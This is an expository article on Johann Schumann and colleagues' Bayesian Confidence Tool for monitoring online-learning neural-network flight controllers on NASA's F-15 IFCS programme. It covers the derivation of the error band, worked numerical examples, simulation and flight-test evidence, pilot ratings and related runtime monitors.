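# Johann Schumann's Bayesian confidence tools for adaptive and learning flight control systems

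## Why a flight controller that learns is hard to verify

In 2004 Gupta and Schumann, two computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, proposed a way to check a neural network that keeps learning while it helps to fly an aircraft. Their paper, *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describes a program called the Confidence Tool, which computes an error band around the network's output. The band is an interval that should contain the true value with 95% probability, if the program's statistical model holds. Engineers could use the tool to test the network before deployment, and then in flight as a runtime monitor, which is software that checks another component as it runs and reports when it may be failing.

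Johann Schumann came to this problem from theorem proving. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a doctorate (1991) and a habilitation (2000, the German qualification for a professorship) from the Technical University of Munich, both on programs that prove theorems automatically. In May 1999 he joined the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames, where one of his projects was verifying controllers based on neural networks. He worked on the Confidence Tool mainly with Pramod Gupta. Several of the papers were also co-written by Stephen Jacklin of Ames and by engineers at Dryden, the NASA centre at Edwards, California, that flew the aircraft. Schumann later returned to runtime monitoring with Yuning He in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, which concerns a camera-based network that guides an uncrewed aircraft down the middle of a runway.

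### From fixed gains to online learning

A conventional flight controller subtracts the measured motion of the aircraft from the desired motion and turns the difference into movements of the control surfaces. In the most widely used design the command u is a sum of three terms:

u = K_P·ε + K_I·∫ε dt + K_D·dε/dt

Here ε is the error, and the three constants, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers choose the gains before the system goes into operation. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005) that if performance then degrades, the only remedy is to stop the system and retune it. That does not help a pilot whose aileron has just jammed. An adaptive controller keeps changing its own parameters during flight. When those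 parameters are the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, this process is called online learning.

Gain scheduling is a simpler technique that gives some of the same benefit. Engineers work out sets of gains in advance for a list of flight conditions, and the flight computer selects the set that fits the current airspeed and altitude. Jacklin and colleagues warn against using a learning system where gain scheduling would do. But gain scheduling depends on well-defined operating conditions, which are rare when an aircraft is damaged.

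### The controller on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) programme aimed to flight-test neural-network control on a modified F-15 fighter. The aircraft had canards, extra control surfaces in front of the wings. Moving them changes the airflow over the wing, so the aircraft could simulate wing damage while intact, as Gupta, Guenther and colleagues explain in their 2005 paper on the programme's second-generation controller.

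In that controller each cycle begins with the pilot's stick. The software combines the stick command with sensor readings (airspeed, angle of attack, altitude) to form the desired roll, pitch and yaw rates, that is, how fast the aircraft should be rotating about each of its three axes. The next step is dynamic inversion. An ordinary aerodynamic model takes the positions of the control surfaces and predicts how the aircraft will rotate; dynamic inversion runs such a model backwards, from the wanted rotation to the surface movements that should produce it. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues give the calculation in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006). In outline it is

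surface deflection = B⁻¹ × (commanded angular acceleration − acceleration already due to the aircraft's current motion)

where the matrix B records how much angular acceleration each surface produces. They applied this to roll and pitch, and left yaw to a more classical controller.

While B describes the real aircraft, the actual rates follow the desired ones closely, and a conventional compensator corrects the small errors. But B becomes wrong if one of the stabilators jams. These are the moving horizontal tail surfaces, which supply most of this aircraft's control in both pitch and roll. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (2009) that with one stabilator stuck, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also a significant rolling moment. The actual rates then deviate from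 the desired ones.

The neural network's job is to remove that deviation. It is a Sigma-Pi network, named after the mathematical symbols for sum and product, and its output is

U_ad = Wᵀ·B_a

where B_a is a list of functions of the inputs (pilot and control commands, sensor readings, constants) and W holds the weights. In the general form the network multiplies these functions together in many combinations before summing them. The version that flew left out the nested products to keep the number of weights down. There was one network per axis, with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. Eighty times a second a learning rule shifted the weights by an amount that depended on the current error and on a constant called the adaptation gain, while a damping term held back their growth. The output U_ad then corrected the commanded acceleration before the inversion step, so that even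 a faulty B would lead to roughly the right surface movements.

The controller works on the error, and nothing in this loop identifies what has broken. NASA therefore calls the method "direct adaptive" in its summary of the second-generation design.

The first-generation controller estimated how the aircraft had changed, then used the result to control it. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists its parts. A network trained on wind-tunnel data, and fixed during flight, gave a first estimate of the aircraft's stability and control characteristics. A separate algorithm estimated the same characteristics from flight data. A Dynamic Cell Structure network, which adds cells as it learns, stored the differences between the two estimates as a map over flight conditions, and a control algorithm used the updated values. An engineer could at least compare those values with aerodynamic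 data. The weights of the second-generation network have no such clear physical meaning, and they act on the controls directly.

### What testing before flight leaves open

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002) describes how to do both for a network that has finished learning. Engineers train the network until the error is small, freeze its weights, test it on data not used in training, and record the smallest, largest and average error. These results apply to the aircraft because it flies with the same network that was tested.

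A network that learns online is never frozen, so ten seconds after a failure it is running on new weights that no engineer has tested. Mackall and colleagues largely left such networks aside and noted that NASA research on them was under way. Mili, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proving cannot certify these systems at all, because those methods rest on assumptions that online learning violates.

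Like any other program, an adaptive one will behave the same way every time it is given the same inputs and starting state, a point Jacklin and colleagues credit to V. Santhanam of Boeing. This answers the objection that a learning controller is unpredictable in principle, and it ought to let engineers replay a recorded flight and see exactly what the network did.

Neither condition is easy to ensure in flight, however. Jacklin (2006) noted in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that most controllers are deterministic, but the environment in which they learn is not. The inputs include sensor noise, the pilot's reactions and the effects of the damage on the airflow. The starting state also varies, because a controller may have to restart in mid-flight after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches adaptation on.

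The variety of possible damage also makes verification hard. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to analyse all the important scenarios ahead of time. NASA's plan for the second-generation flights illustrates how short a list engineers can work through. Software would hold the right stabilator at one of five positions (its trim setting, and two or four degrees to either side) or multiply the canard command by a factor between 0.8 and −0.5. Engineers can test all of these in a simulator first, but real damage need not resemble any of them. If engineers could list every kind of damage, they could compute gains for each and would have much less need of a network that learns.

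### Convergence, speed and stability

Jacklin and colleagues accepted the point about determinism and saw the real difficulty in the learning process. Verifiers have to show that the process converges repeatably on a good solution, that it does so quickly enough to be useful, and that it remains stable while converging.

Learning can converge to the wrong solution even when a controller has only one parameter. Suppose the curve of error against that parameter has two valleys, one deeper than the other. Steepest-descent learning moves the parameter downhill in steps proportional to the slope. If it starts above the shallow valley, it stops at the bottom, where the slope is zero, and never reaches the deeper one. If it starts on the far side of the deep valley, it finds the right answer. An engineer can plot the curve for one parameter and see both valleys, but the transfer matrices and networks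 in modern controllers typically have dozens of parameters, often more than the system has degrees of freedom, and many locally good solutions then usually exist. Starting from the same point every time would make the outcome repeatable, but restarts in flight rule that out. The Confidence Tool does not solve this problem, since one of its acknowledged weaknesses is that it cannot distinguish a local solution from the global one.

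In systems that learn a model of how control inputs change the aircraft's motion, good control can also cause learning to go wrong. Once control is good, the inputs hardly vary, and most of the variation left in the measurements is sensor noise. If learning continues, the algorithm starts fitting the noise, and the learned model decays towards zero. Engineers can switch learning off at intervals or add small deliberate disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such ad hoc fixes very hard to verify too. The second-generation F-15 controller used a similar fix, a dead zone that stopped adaptation when the error was small. Its designers set the thresholds in a simulator at 120% of the error signal from a healthy aircraft, but some later proved unsuitable for a damaged one.

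After damage, a learning controller may have only a few seconds to adapt, according to Jacklin and colleagues. At 80 updates a second, three seconds allow 240 adjustments to the network's weights. No analytical method guarantees convergence within a set time unless engineers make assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics, and damage puts those assumptions in doubt. Raising the adaptation gain speeds up learning but may also disturb the aircraft more while the network learns. Burken and colleagues reported in 2006 that too high a gain causes large transients in the network's output, as weights spike and sometimes change sign before they settle.

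For a controller with fixed gains, engineers have had reliable methods since the last century for assessing stability by finding how high the gains can go before the aircraft over-corrects and begins to swing. For learning systems, the main analytical tool is Lyapunov's method, which treats the system as having a kind of energy and shows that this energy never increases. A successful proof establishes that the errors are ultimately bounded, but not how large the bound is or how long the system takes to come within it.

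A Lyapunov proof can guarantee that a controller's errors stay bounded and still allow oscillations far too wide for a pilot. On the F-15, such a proof covered the general architecture and guaranteed bounds on both the tracking error and the network's weights, yet the second-generation controller was prone to oscillation in flight. In their 2009 paper, Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to one of the network's inputs, a command computed from the same error that drove the learning. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four to five cycles, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the delay caused errors that the network could not remove. Those errors made the weight on that input grow. The larger weight acted like a higher gain and produced oscillations, which added to the error and made the weight grow faster still.

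Schumann's general answer to such problems was to keep checking the software after it enters service. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), he argued that testing can only be finite and that monitoring in operation should deal with behaviour nobody foresaw. For programs too large to verify, he described running a small, verified checker on every result. For example, a program that finds the prime factors of a large number is complicated, but a checker can easily multiply the factors together to see whether they are right.

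No such check exists for the F-15's correction signal, because nobody knows in advance what the right correction is for an aircraft that has just lost a control surface. The deviation in the rates shows whether things are improving, but only after the aircraft has moved. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues wrote that without the Confidence Tool they had no way to quantify the errors in the network's output. They meant the tool to show how far a pilot or another program can trust that output at a given moment, not whether the learning will eventually succeed.

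## How the Confidence Tool computes an error band

A neural network in operation has one value for each weight and produces one output, but the Confidence Tool treats the weights as uncertain. Many sets of weights would fit the flight data about equally well, and each would give a slightly different output. The more spread out these outputs are, the wider the error band. In his 2006 slides, Jacklin noted that this makes it possible to evaluate the network without knowing the correct weights.

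Gupta and Schumann describe a Bayesian calculation that uses the history of the training data and the network's parameters, and assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues add that the band comes from the posterior distribution of the weights, meaning the probabilities of the possible weights given the data. Neither paper gives the equations, though the second cites Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook on neural networks. The derivation below is the standard textbook one, which Dybowski and Roberts (2001) set out for medical uses in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The tool's code may differ in detail.

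### From uncertain weights to a band

The calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data arrive. The prior for each weight is usually a normal distribution centred on zero with precision α. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a large α means the weights are probably small.

Each training sample pairs an input x with a target t, the value the network should have produced. The tool models t as the output of a network with the correct weights, plus normally distributed noise that has precision β and is independent across samples. On an aircraft, t is the right correction, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers could estimate it afterwards from the difference between the angular acceleration the controller commanded and the one the aircraft achieved, but the estimate would include some sensor noise and delay.

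Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a set of weights by the probability of the data given those weights. Under these assumptions the product is proportional to exp(−S(w)), where

S(w) = (β/2) Σ(t − y(x; w))² + (α/2) Σw²

The first sum, over the samples, penalises a poor fit, and the second, over the weights, penalises large weights. The most probable weights, w*, minimise S.

The more steeply S rises around w*, the less uncertain the weights are, because a small departure from w* makes the fit much worse. The calculation represents this steepness with a matrix A of the second derivatives of S with respect to the weights, evaluated at w*. It then approximates S with a quadratic function that has the same curvature at w*, which makes the posterior a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance A⁻¹.

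The last step converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the output. Let g be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, at the current input. A small change Δw in the weights changes the output by about gᵀΔw, so the weights contribute gᵀA⁻¹g to the output's variance. The noise contributes 1/β. The total is

σ²(x) = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

and, since a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, the band is y(x; w*) ± 1.96σ(x).

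This band estimates where the next noisy observation will fall. Leaving out 1/β gives a narrower band for the underlying, noise-free value. Dybowski and Roberts call the wider band a prediction interval and the narrower one a confidence interval. Gupta and Schumann wrote that the "actual value" should lie within their band, which could describe either. A pilot presumably cares about the underlying value, which is the correction the aircraft needs.

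For the Sigma-Pi network on the F-15 the algebra is simple. Its output is WᵀB_a, a weighted sum of functions of the inputs, so g is just B_a and

A = αI + β Σ B_aB_aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. S is already a quadratic bowl in this case, so with α and β given the normal posterior is exact. Each new sample adds one term to A, which means that the software can update the band every cycle without storing the whole flight. The tool also handled networks with a single hidden layer. There the output is not a weighted sum of fixed functions, and both the bowl and the conversion through g are approximations.

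### A network with one weight

For example, in the smallest possible network, y = wx, the derivative g is x. With α = 1 and β = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and A is the single number 1 + 100·Σx².

Before any data arrive, A is 1, and the variance at x = 0.5 is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which gives a band of ±1.00. Four observations at x = 0.5 raise A to 101. The variance there falls to 0.01 + 0.25/101, or about 0.0125, and the band shrinks to ±0.22. At x = 3, the same four observations leave a variance of 0.01 + 9/101, or about 0.099.

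| Data so far | A | Band at x = 0.5 | Band at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | ±1.00 | ±5.88 |
| 4 observations at x = 0.5 | 101 | ±0.22 | ±0.62 |
| 400 observations at x = 0.5 | 10,001 | ±0.20 | ±0.20 |

The band is wider at x = 3 because an error in the slope w affects the output more as x moves away from zero. This is useful in a monitor because a network that has learned only from gentle manoeuvres gets a wide band when the pilot first pulls hard on the stick. After 400 observations, or five seconds of flight at 80 updates a second, hardly any uncertainty about the weight remains, and the band at both inputs settles at the noise floor of 1.96 × 0.1.

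The last row also depends on the relation being a straight line through zero. If the true curve bends between 0.5 and 3, the band at x = 3 is just as narrow but may be wrong.

### What makes the band widen after a failure

A does not contain the targets, so when the network's output is linear in its weights and α and β are fixed, the width of the band depends on which inputs the network has received and is unaffected by how well it predicted the targets.

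Suppose that in the one-weight example the first four targets were all 1, so w* is about 1.98. Then a failure changes the correct weight to −2, and the next four observations, again at x = 0.5, are all −1. A rises to 201 and the band narrows slightly, to ±0.21, even though the network is now badly wrong. The most probable weight is 0, halfway between the old value and the new, so the band runs from −0.21 to 0.21 while every observation is either 1 or −1.

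Yet in NASA's simulations the band did widen after a failure, so this account must be missing something. One possibility is that the software re-estimates the noise level as it runs. Dybowski and Roberts give a simple estimate by Robert Tibshirani, the average squared difference between targets and outputs. In the example that average is now 1, so β drops from 100 to 1 and the band at x = 0.5 grows to ±2.04.

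The software might also discount old data. If it discarded all old data when a failure occurred, the band would jump back to ±1.00, then shrink to ±0.22 around an output of −0.99 after four new observations. But it would first have to detect the failure. It could instead discount old data at a steady rate without detecting the failure, but the band would always be somewhat wider and would not signal when something breaks.

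The third possibility is that the inputs changed. In the simulated canard failure that Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe, the pilot began a series of doublets (a push on the stick one way, then the other) around the time of the failure. Those commands would widen the band by taking the network to inputs for which it had little data, just as moving from x = 0.5 to x = 3 widens the band from ±0.22 to ±0.62. Later doublets would produce a narrower band because the network would by then have data from the earlier ones, and the band in the simulation did narrow in this way.

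Gupta and Schumann's three simulated runs offer limited support for the explanation from new inputs. Even in the run without damage, the band widened when the pilot issued a command, then narrowed again. It widened much more in the runs where a control surface stuck at the same moment as the command, so the command alone cannot account for the whole effect. The damage may have caused the extra widening through the inputs too, because the network takes in sensor readings and control commands, and both change when a surface jams.

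Jacklin and colleagues report that the tool needs two tuning parameters, which engineers compute from preliminary information about the process noise and the measurement noise. This suggests that the noise levels are set in advance rather than re-estimated in flight. In filtering, "process noise" means random drift in the quantity being estimated. If the tool models the weights as drifting, it discounts old data automatically. But with fixed noise levels, a standard linear Kalman filter, the best-known method of this kind, also computes its variance without using the errors.

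New inputs, perhaps with some discounting, therefore seem the more likely explanation, but there is little evidence, and neither simulation paper separates the possible causes. An engineer with the software could find out by running it twice on the same recorded inputs with different errors. If the two bands matched, that would show that the errors do not affect the band.

The answer affects how a pilot should read the band. If its width depends on the inputs, a wide band means the aircraft has entered unfamiliar conditions, but the band could stay narrow if a fault changed the correct weights while the inputs stayed much the same. If its width depends on re-estimated noise, the band would widen after such a fault, but only once errors had appeared, and a plot of the tracking error would show those too.

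### Where the statistical assumptions can fail

Even with the right formula, the 95% figure holds only within the model. Dybowski and Roberts explain that if one drew many samples and built a classical 95% interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A Bayesian interval gives a probability for one set of data, given the prior and the noise model. Engineers have to test the calibration of bands computed in flight by checking against known values whether 95% of them contain the true value.

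The assumption that samples are independent is doubtful at 80 updates a second. An error caused by a gust or a delayed signal lasts for several cycles, so neighbouring samples contain much of the same information. If the noise in neighbouring samples has a correlation of 0.9, the 80 samples from one second carry about as much information on a constant input as five independent ones. In the one-weight example, with all 80 samples taken at x = 0.5, the standard formula gives a band of ±0.24 at x = 3. A calculation that allowed for the correlation would give ±0.55.

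The formula also treats the inputs as exact, although several of them come from sensors. Dybowski and Roberts report an extension by Wright for small input noise. It adds a term equal to the variance of the input noise multiplied by the square of the output's slope with respect to the input, so leaving it out matters more where the output changes quickly. With w = 2 and an input error of 0.05, the band at x = 0.5 after four observations grows from ±0.22 to ±0.29 when the term is included.

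The derivation centres the band on the output of the most probable weights, but the controller uses whatever weights its learning rule has reached. That rule, with its damping term and dead zone, need not minimise S. If learning has only brought w to 1 in the example, the network's output at x = 0.5 is 0.5, and a band of ±0.22 around it runs from 0.28 to 0.72, which misses the observed value of 1. Dybowski and Roberts list training that stops too early as a source of error separate from the uncertainty due to limited data.

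Jacklin and colleagues concede that the tool cannot tell a local solution from the global one. This is because the matrix A measures the curvature of S at the bottom of only one valley, and a shallow valley can have the same curvature as a deep one and so produce the same band. Suppose that two solutions are equally probable, one giving an output of 1 and the other −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives ±0.20 for either solution. For classification networks, Dybowski and Roberts describe a remedy that averages over the separate peaks of the posterior and adds a term for the disagreement between them. In this example, it would give a standard deviation of about 1.0 instead of 0.1. But the software would first have to find the peaks, which would be difficult for a flight computer in the seconds after a failure.

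This problem should affect the Sigma-Pi network less than the general warning implies. When weights enter linearly and α is above zero, S has only one minimum. Separate minima arise in networks with hidden layers. Jacklin and colleagues attribute the problem more generally to surplus parameters and considered removing them, but engineers rarely understand the physical system well enough to do so, and a weight near zero in one test condition may be highly important in another.

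A network can also be too simple. The version that flew lacked the nested products, so it could represent fewer kinds of damage. If no set of weights can reproduce the correction that a damaged aircraft needs, more data will narrow the band without making the output more accurate. Dybowski and Roberts treat doubt about the model's structure as a separate source of uncertainty. The one approach they mention is to compare a range of structures, and they knew of no one who had applied it to neural networks.

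### Related measures

The Dynamic Cell Structure network in the first-generation F-15 design had its own measure, the validity index, which Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Predicting with Confidence*. The index is an estimated confidence interval for each network output, based on statistics that the software gathers during learning. In her dissertation, *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (2005), Liu found that the index identified regions where data were sparse or learning was inadequate. In the one-weight example, by contrast, an error band with fixed noise responds only to sparse data.

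Liu also placed a separate detector at the network's input. It learns what normal data look like and flags anything else, without using the network's output. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses the duration and degree of novelty in the flagged data to distinguish a transient from a failure. This would help interpret the Confidence Tool's band, which can widen after an ordinary pilot command as well as after damage.

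*Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (Schumann and Liu, 2006) brings together the validity index for the Dynamic Cell Structure network and confidence levels for the Sigma-Pi network. It also defines parameter sensitivity and parameter confidence, which together describe how the quality of each weight affects the output. Their natural counterparts in the derivation are, respectively, the weight's entry in g and its variance on the diagonal of A⁻¹. After four observations in the one-weight example, the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.10. At x = 3 the sensitivity is 3, so the weight contributes about 0.30 to the standard deviation of the output.

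The standard deviations of individual weights can mislead when several weights have the same effect on the output. If two weights replace w and both multiply x, the data determine only their sum. With the same prior on each and the same four observations, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, while their sum has a standard deviation of 0.10. An engineer who checked only the individual weights would conclude that the network had learned very little, even though its output at x = 0.5 is as certain as before.

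Some of the same group also built an envelope tool, which addresses the aircraft's handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly it. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, describes this tool and the Confidence Tool as related Bayesian programs that produce intervals for the controller's signals. The two tools would pass information about handling qualities to the flight's planner, which was the pilot on the F-15 and could be another program on an autonomous vehicle. A pilot can use an estimate of how the aircraft will handle more directly than an error band around an internal correction signal.

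Johnson, Mühlegg and Szukalski (2015), in *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression*, describe a later monitor for the same problem. It monitors an adaptive controller that augments a conventional linearising one. The monitor fits a Bayesian linear regression, which is linear in its weights, to data recorded during operation. It then predicts what the adaptive controller's output should be and detects behaviour that departs from the prediction. They tested it in a simulation of an aircraft with wing rock, a rolling oscillation that can develop at high angles of attack.

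The Confidence Tool fixes the probability at 95% and computes the width of the band, while Johnson and colleagues fix an error interval and compute the probability that the observation error lies within it. If engineers in the one-weight example can tolerate an error of 0.3, the probability of staying within that limit after four observations is about 99% at x = 0.5 and 66% at x = 3. Fixing the interval suits a safety requirement better, since engineers usually know how large an error the aircraft can tolerate and want to know how likely a larger one is. The probability still depends on the regression model, so correlated samples or a poor choice of functions would distort it as they do the band.

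## What the simulations and flight tests showed

The published evidence on the Confidence Tool's performance comes mainly from four simulated runs and one later set of plots from the F-15 programme.

### Simulated failures

Gupta and Schumann built the tool in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems, on top of a model of the F-15 and its controller. In each of their three runs, the pilot issued a command after 1.5 seconds. In the first run the aircraft had no faults, and the network produced only a small output to correct for inaccuracies in the aerodynamic model. In the other two runs a control surface stuck, at a different angle each time, and both the network's output and the error band were much larger.

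The band was widest in the third run, where the damage had brought the aircraft close to its stability limit. Its width increased with the severity of the problem, as engineers would want from a monitor. But the network's output also swung widely in that run, and a much simpler program that looked for large swings would have raised an alarm too. Gupta and Schumann did not compare the band with any simpler check, so it is unclear whether the band would have given an earlier or more reliable warning.

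Gupta and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, the real-time F-15 simulator at Dryden, in which one person flies from a cockpit and another runs the console. At a simulated 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, the band widened after the canard failure and narrowed during the pilot's later doublets. They took this as a clear sign that the network was learning to compensate for the failure.

That reading may be right, but in the textbook calculation the band also narrows as more data arrive. A plot of the tracking error from the same run would have helped show which explanation was correct. Engineers could also repeat the run with the adaptation gain set too low for the network to learn successfully. If the band still narrowed, it would be measuring the amount of data rather than how well the network had learned.

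### Handling qualities

In the abstract for the same paper, Gupta and colleagues had promised to explain how the tool's measure relates to the aircraft's handling. To measure handling, they fitted a simple formula to the way the aircraft's pitch rate responds to the stick:

pitch rate / stick position = K(s + L)e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

Here s is the variable that engineers use to describe responses at different frequencies, K is a gain and L depends on the wing's lift. The frequency ω describes how quickly the aircraft responds, the damping ζ how fast any oscillation dies away, and τ is a delay. The results were:

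| Aircraft | Damping ζ | Frequency ω | Delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.1 | 2.9 rad/s | 0.005 s |
| Damaged, after the network had trained fully | 0.63 | 2.02 rad/s | 0.026 s |

The damaged aircraft's natural frequency was about 30% lower, and its response included an oscillation because its damping was below 1. The delay was five times as long as before. Long delays can cause pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive too late and add to the motion they are meant to stop, but this delay amounts to only about 3 degrees of a cycle at 2 rad/s. The formula fitted the damaged aircraft less well, so the three numbers describe it less completely. The comparison also did not include a damaged aircraft with the network switched off, so it cannot show how much the network contributed.

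In another set of runs, Gupta and colleagues did compare the aircraft's behavior with the network on and off. They multiplied the canard command by factors between −0.5 and 2, where 1 is normal. The network noticeably reduced the jolt at the moment of failure for negative factors, but hardly changed it for positive factors, where the jolt was smaller even without the network. The network did not noticeably change how the aircraft responded to the stick afterwards in either case, and they concluded that its presence should not affect handling qualities. If so, the width of a band around the network's output could indicate little about handling in those cases after the jolt.

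The paper reports no band widths for these runs, which used a separate Simulink model, so it does not show whether wider bands went with worse handling. Testing that would have required measuring both band width and handling quality in many runs with damage. Pham (2007) proposed using a confidence tool's output as an indication of how much pilots have to compensate for the aircraft's faults, which is part of how they rate handling. The proposal appears in *Validation and Verification of Aircraft Control Software for Control Improvement*, a master's project with Schumann on the committee. The project itself tuned a conventional type of controller for an F-14.

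### From the simulator to the F-15

Jacklin listed the tool in his October 2006 slides as "Tested on NASA Dryden IFCS F-15". One slide shows its confidence measure for the pitch axis together with the errors of the conventional compensator, for a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator. The labels point to high confidence and small control errors.

This is better evidence than the simulated runs in one respect, because it compares the tool's output with a separate measure of control performance. But a tool that always reported high confidence would also match the results whenever errors were small. A more useful test is whether confidence falls when errors grow, or preferably before. The slides include no measure of how closely confidence and errors were related.

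It is also unclear from the slides whether the tool ran on the aircraft, in the control room or later on recorded data. Jacklin, Schumann, Bosworth and others called a July 2006 paper *Test Results of a Tool and Method for In-Flight, Adaptive Control System Verification*, which suggests at least that they meant the tool for use in flight. But Soares and Burken, in *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications*, found that flight data were similar to the predictions of the project's Simulink-based verification tools. The Confidence Tool was also a Simulink program, so engineers could have run it on the ground in the same way.

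At least one other monitor in the programme was run on the ground. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a model that predicted the loads on the aircraft's structure. The team tried to install it in the primary flight control processor, but it needed too much memory, so they used it in the control room instead. They later adjusted its limits after comparing it with measured loads, and noted that if it had been on board, each change would have required new flight software and more testing. Adjusting the two tuning parameters of an on-board Confidence Tool would have required the same work. The tool would also have been harder to correct, because no instrument measures what the network's output should be.

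The aircraft carried a safety monitor, called a floating limiter, for the network's commands. It let the commands change freely within a window that moved slowly to follow them. If a command moved too fast and reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it down, and if the command stayed at the edge, the research controller switched off. If a command crossed a wider outer limit, the controller switched off at once. This protected the aircraft from sudden large commands without estimating whether the network was right.

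### What the pilots found

Two pilots evaluated the second-generation controller in 2006, at the same altitude and speed as in Gupta and colleagues' simulation. They flew in formation with an F-18 and tracked one through a 3g turn, then rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The failures included a left stabilator frozen 2 degrees from its trim position, apparently the same failure as in Jacklin's slide. Bomben and colleagues report these ratings for it, where "gross" means moving quickly to a new position and "fine" means holding it:

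| Task and pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| Formation, pilot A | Gross 2, fine 3 | Gross 2, fine 2 |
| Formation, pilot B | Gross 4, fine 3 | Gross 3, fine 4 in pitch and 7 laterally |
| 3g tracking, pilot B, pitch | Gross 2, fine 2.5 | Gross 5, fine 6 |
| 3g tracking, pilot B, lateral | Gross 5, fine 3 | Gross 6, fine 6 |

Pilot A found the aircraft slightly better with the network on, but pilot B mostly found it worse. In the tracking task, pilot B's rating for pilot-induced oscillation in pitch rose from 2 to 4, where 1 means no tendency to oscillate.

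Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that, across the stabilator failures in formation flight, the network generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll. With a stabilator frozen and the network off, moving the stick forwards or backwards produced more roll than pitch. A confidence measure for the pitch axis alone would therefore miss much of the problem.

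Jacklin's slide does not identify the flight, pilot or manoeuvre, so these ratings cannot be matched to its plot. Together, the plot and ratings still show that a network can have high confidence in one record while a pilot finds that the network makes the aircraft harder to fly after the same failure.

Control errors may also be small partly because the pilot is compensating. When pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, the ratings were 6 and 5. On a later flight, again with the network off, they were 3 and 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes say the ratings changed because the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft and were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to get a pure pitch response.

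They add that this habit links the aircraft's pitch and roll rates and could affect how the network's weights adjust. It could also affect an error band, because the data would determine the linked inputs' combined effect much better than their separate effects. The band could then be narrow while the pilot kept moving the stick diagonally, and widen as soon as the pilot moved it straight back.

One of pilot A's flights would have been a good test of the tool. With the stabilator frozen at trim and the network on, the pilot noticed that the handling improved significantly after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the recorded weights also changed significantly. If the error band had narrowed at that point, it would have been tracking a change the pilot could feel, whereas narrowing in the first few seconds would have indicated confidence in the network well before the handling improved.

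### Other monitors tested on the controller

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested two other monitors on the first-generation controller, using a simulator built at West Virginia University. Each test lasted about ten seconds, with 20 data points a second and a failure halfway through. In one test the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface.

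The first monitor was Liu's novelty detector, which here learned from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. It transforms the data and finds the smallest sphere that contains them. This sphere corresponds to an irregular boundary around the original data, and points outside that boundary count as novel. The novelty scores jumped after both failures, more so for the damaged aileron. But 40 seconds of flight includes only a few manoeuvres, so data from a healthy aircraft doing something new could also fall outside the boundary. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold needs sufficient testing for each kind of data.

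In her dissertation, Liu also made this method fast enough for real-time use. When the amount of data doubles, the original calculation takes eight times as long, while hers takes about three times as long.

The second monitor used four functions based on Lyapunov's method to measure how closely the network's internal map matched the incoming data. All four spiked when the failure occurred. They returned almost to zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds, with the locked stabilator, and took longer with the damaged aileron. Engineers can compare this recovery time with the few seconds available after damage. However, the return to near zero shows only that the network has settled, not that the aircraft will handle well.

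*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* adds that these stability functions suit a network that learns from each data point as it arrives. Its experiments used the validity index instead when the network learned from a stored batch.

Schumann and Liu reported that, in experiments on the F-15 control system, the validity index and the confidence levels for the Sigma-Pi network evaluated performance effectively and in real time. Speed matters because a slow monitor would evaluate weights that the controller had already replaced.

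### False alarms, missed failures and calibration

An alarm based on any of these measures needs a threshold. A threshold that is too low will cause false alarms during ordinary manoeuvres, and one that is too high will miss real failures. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of failures detected against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) gives such curves for the stability monitors.

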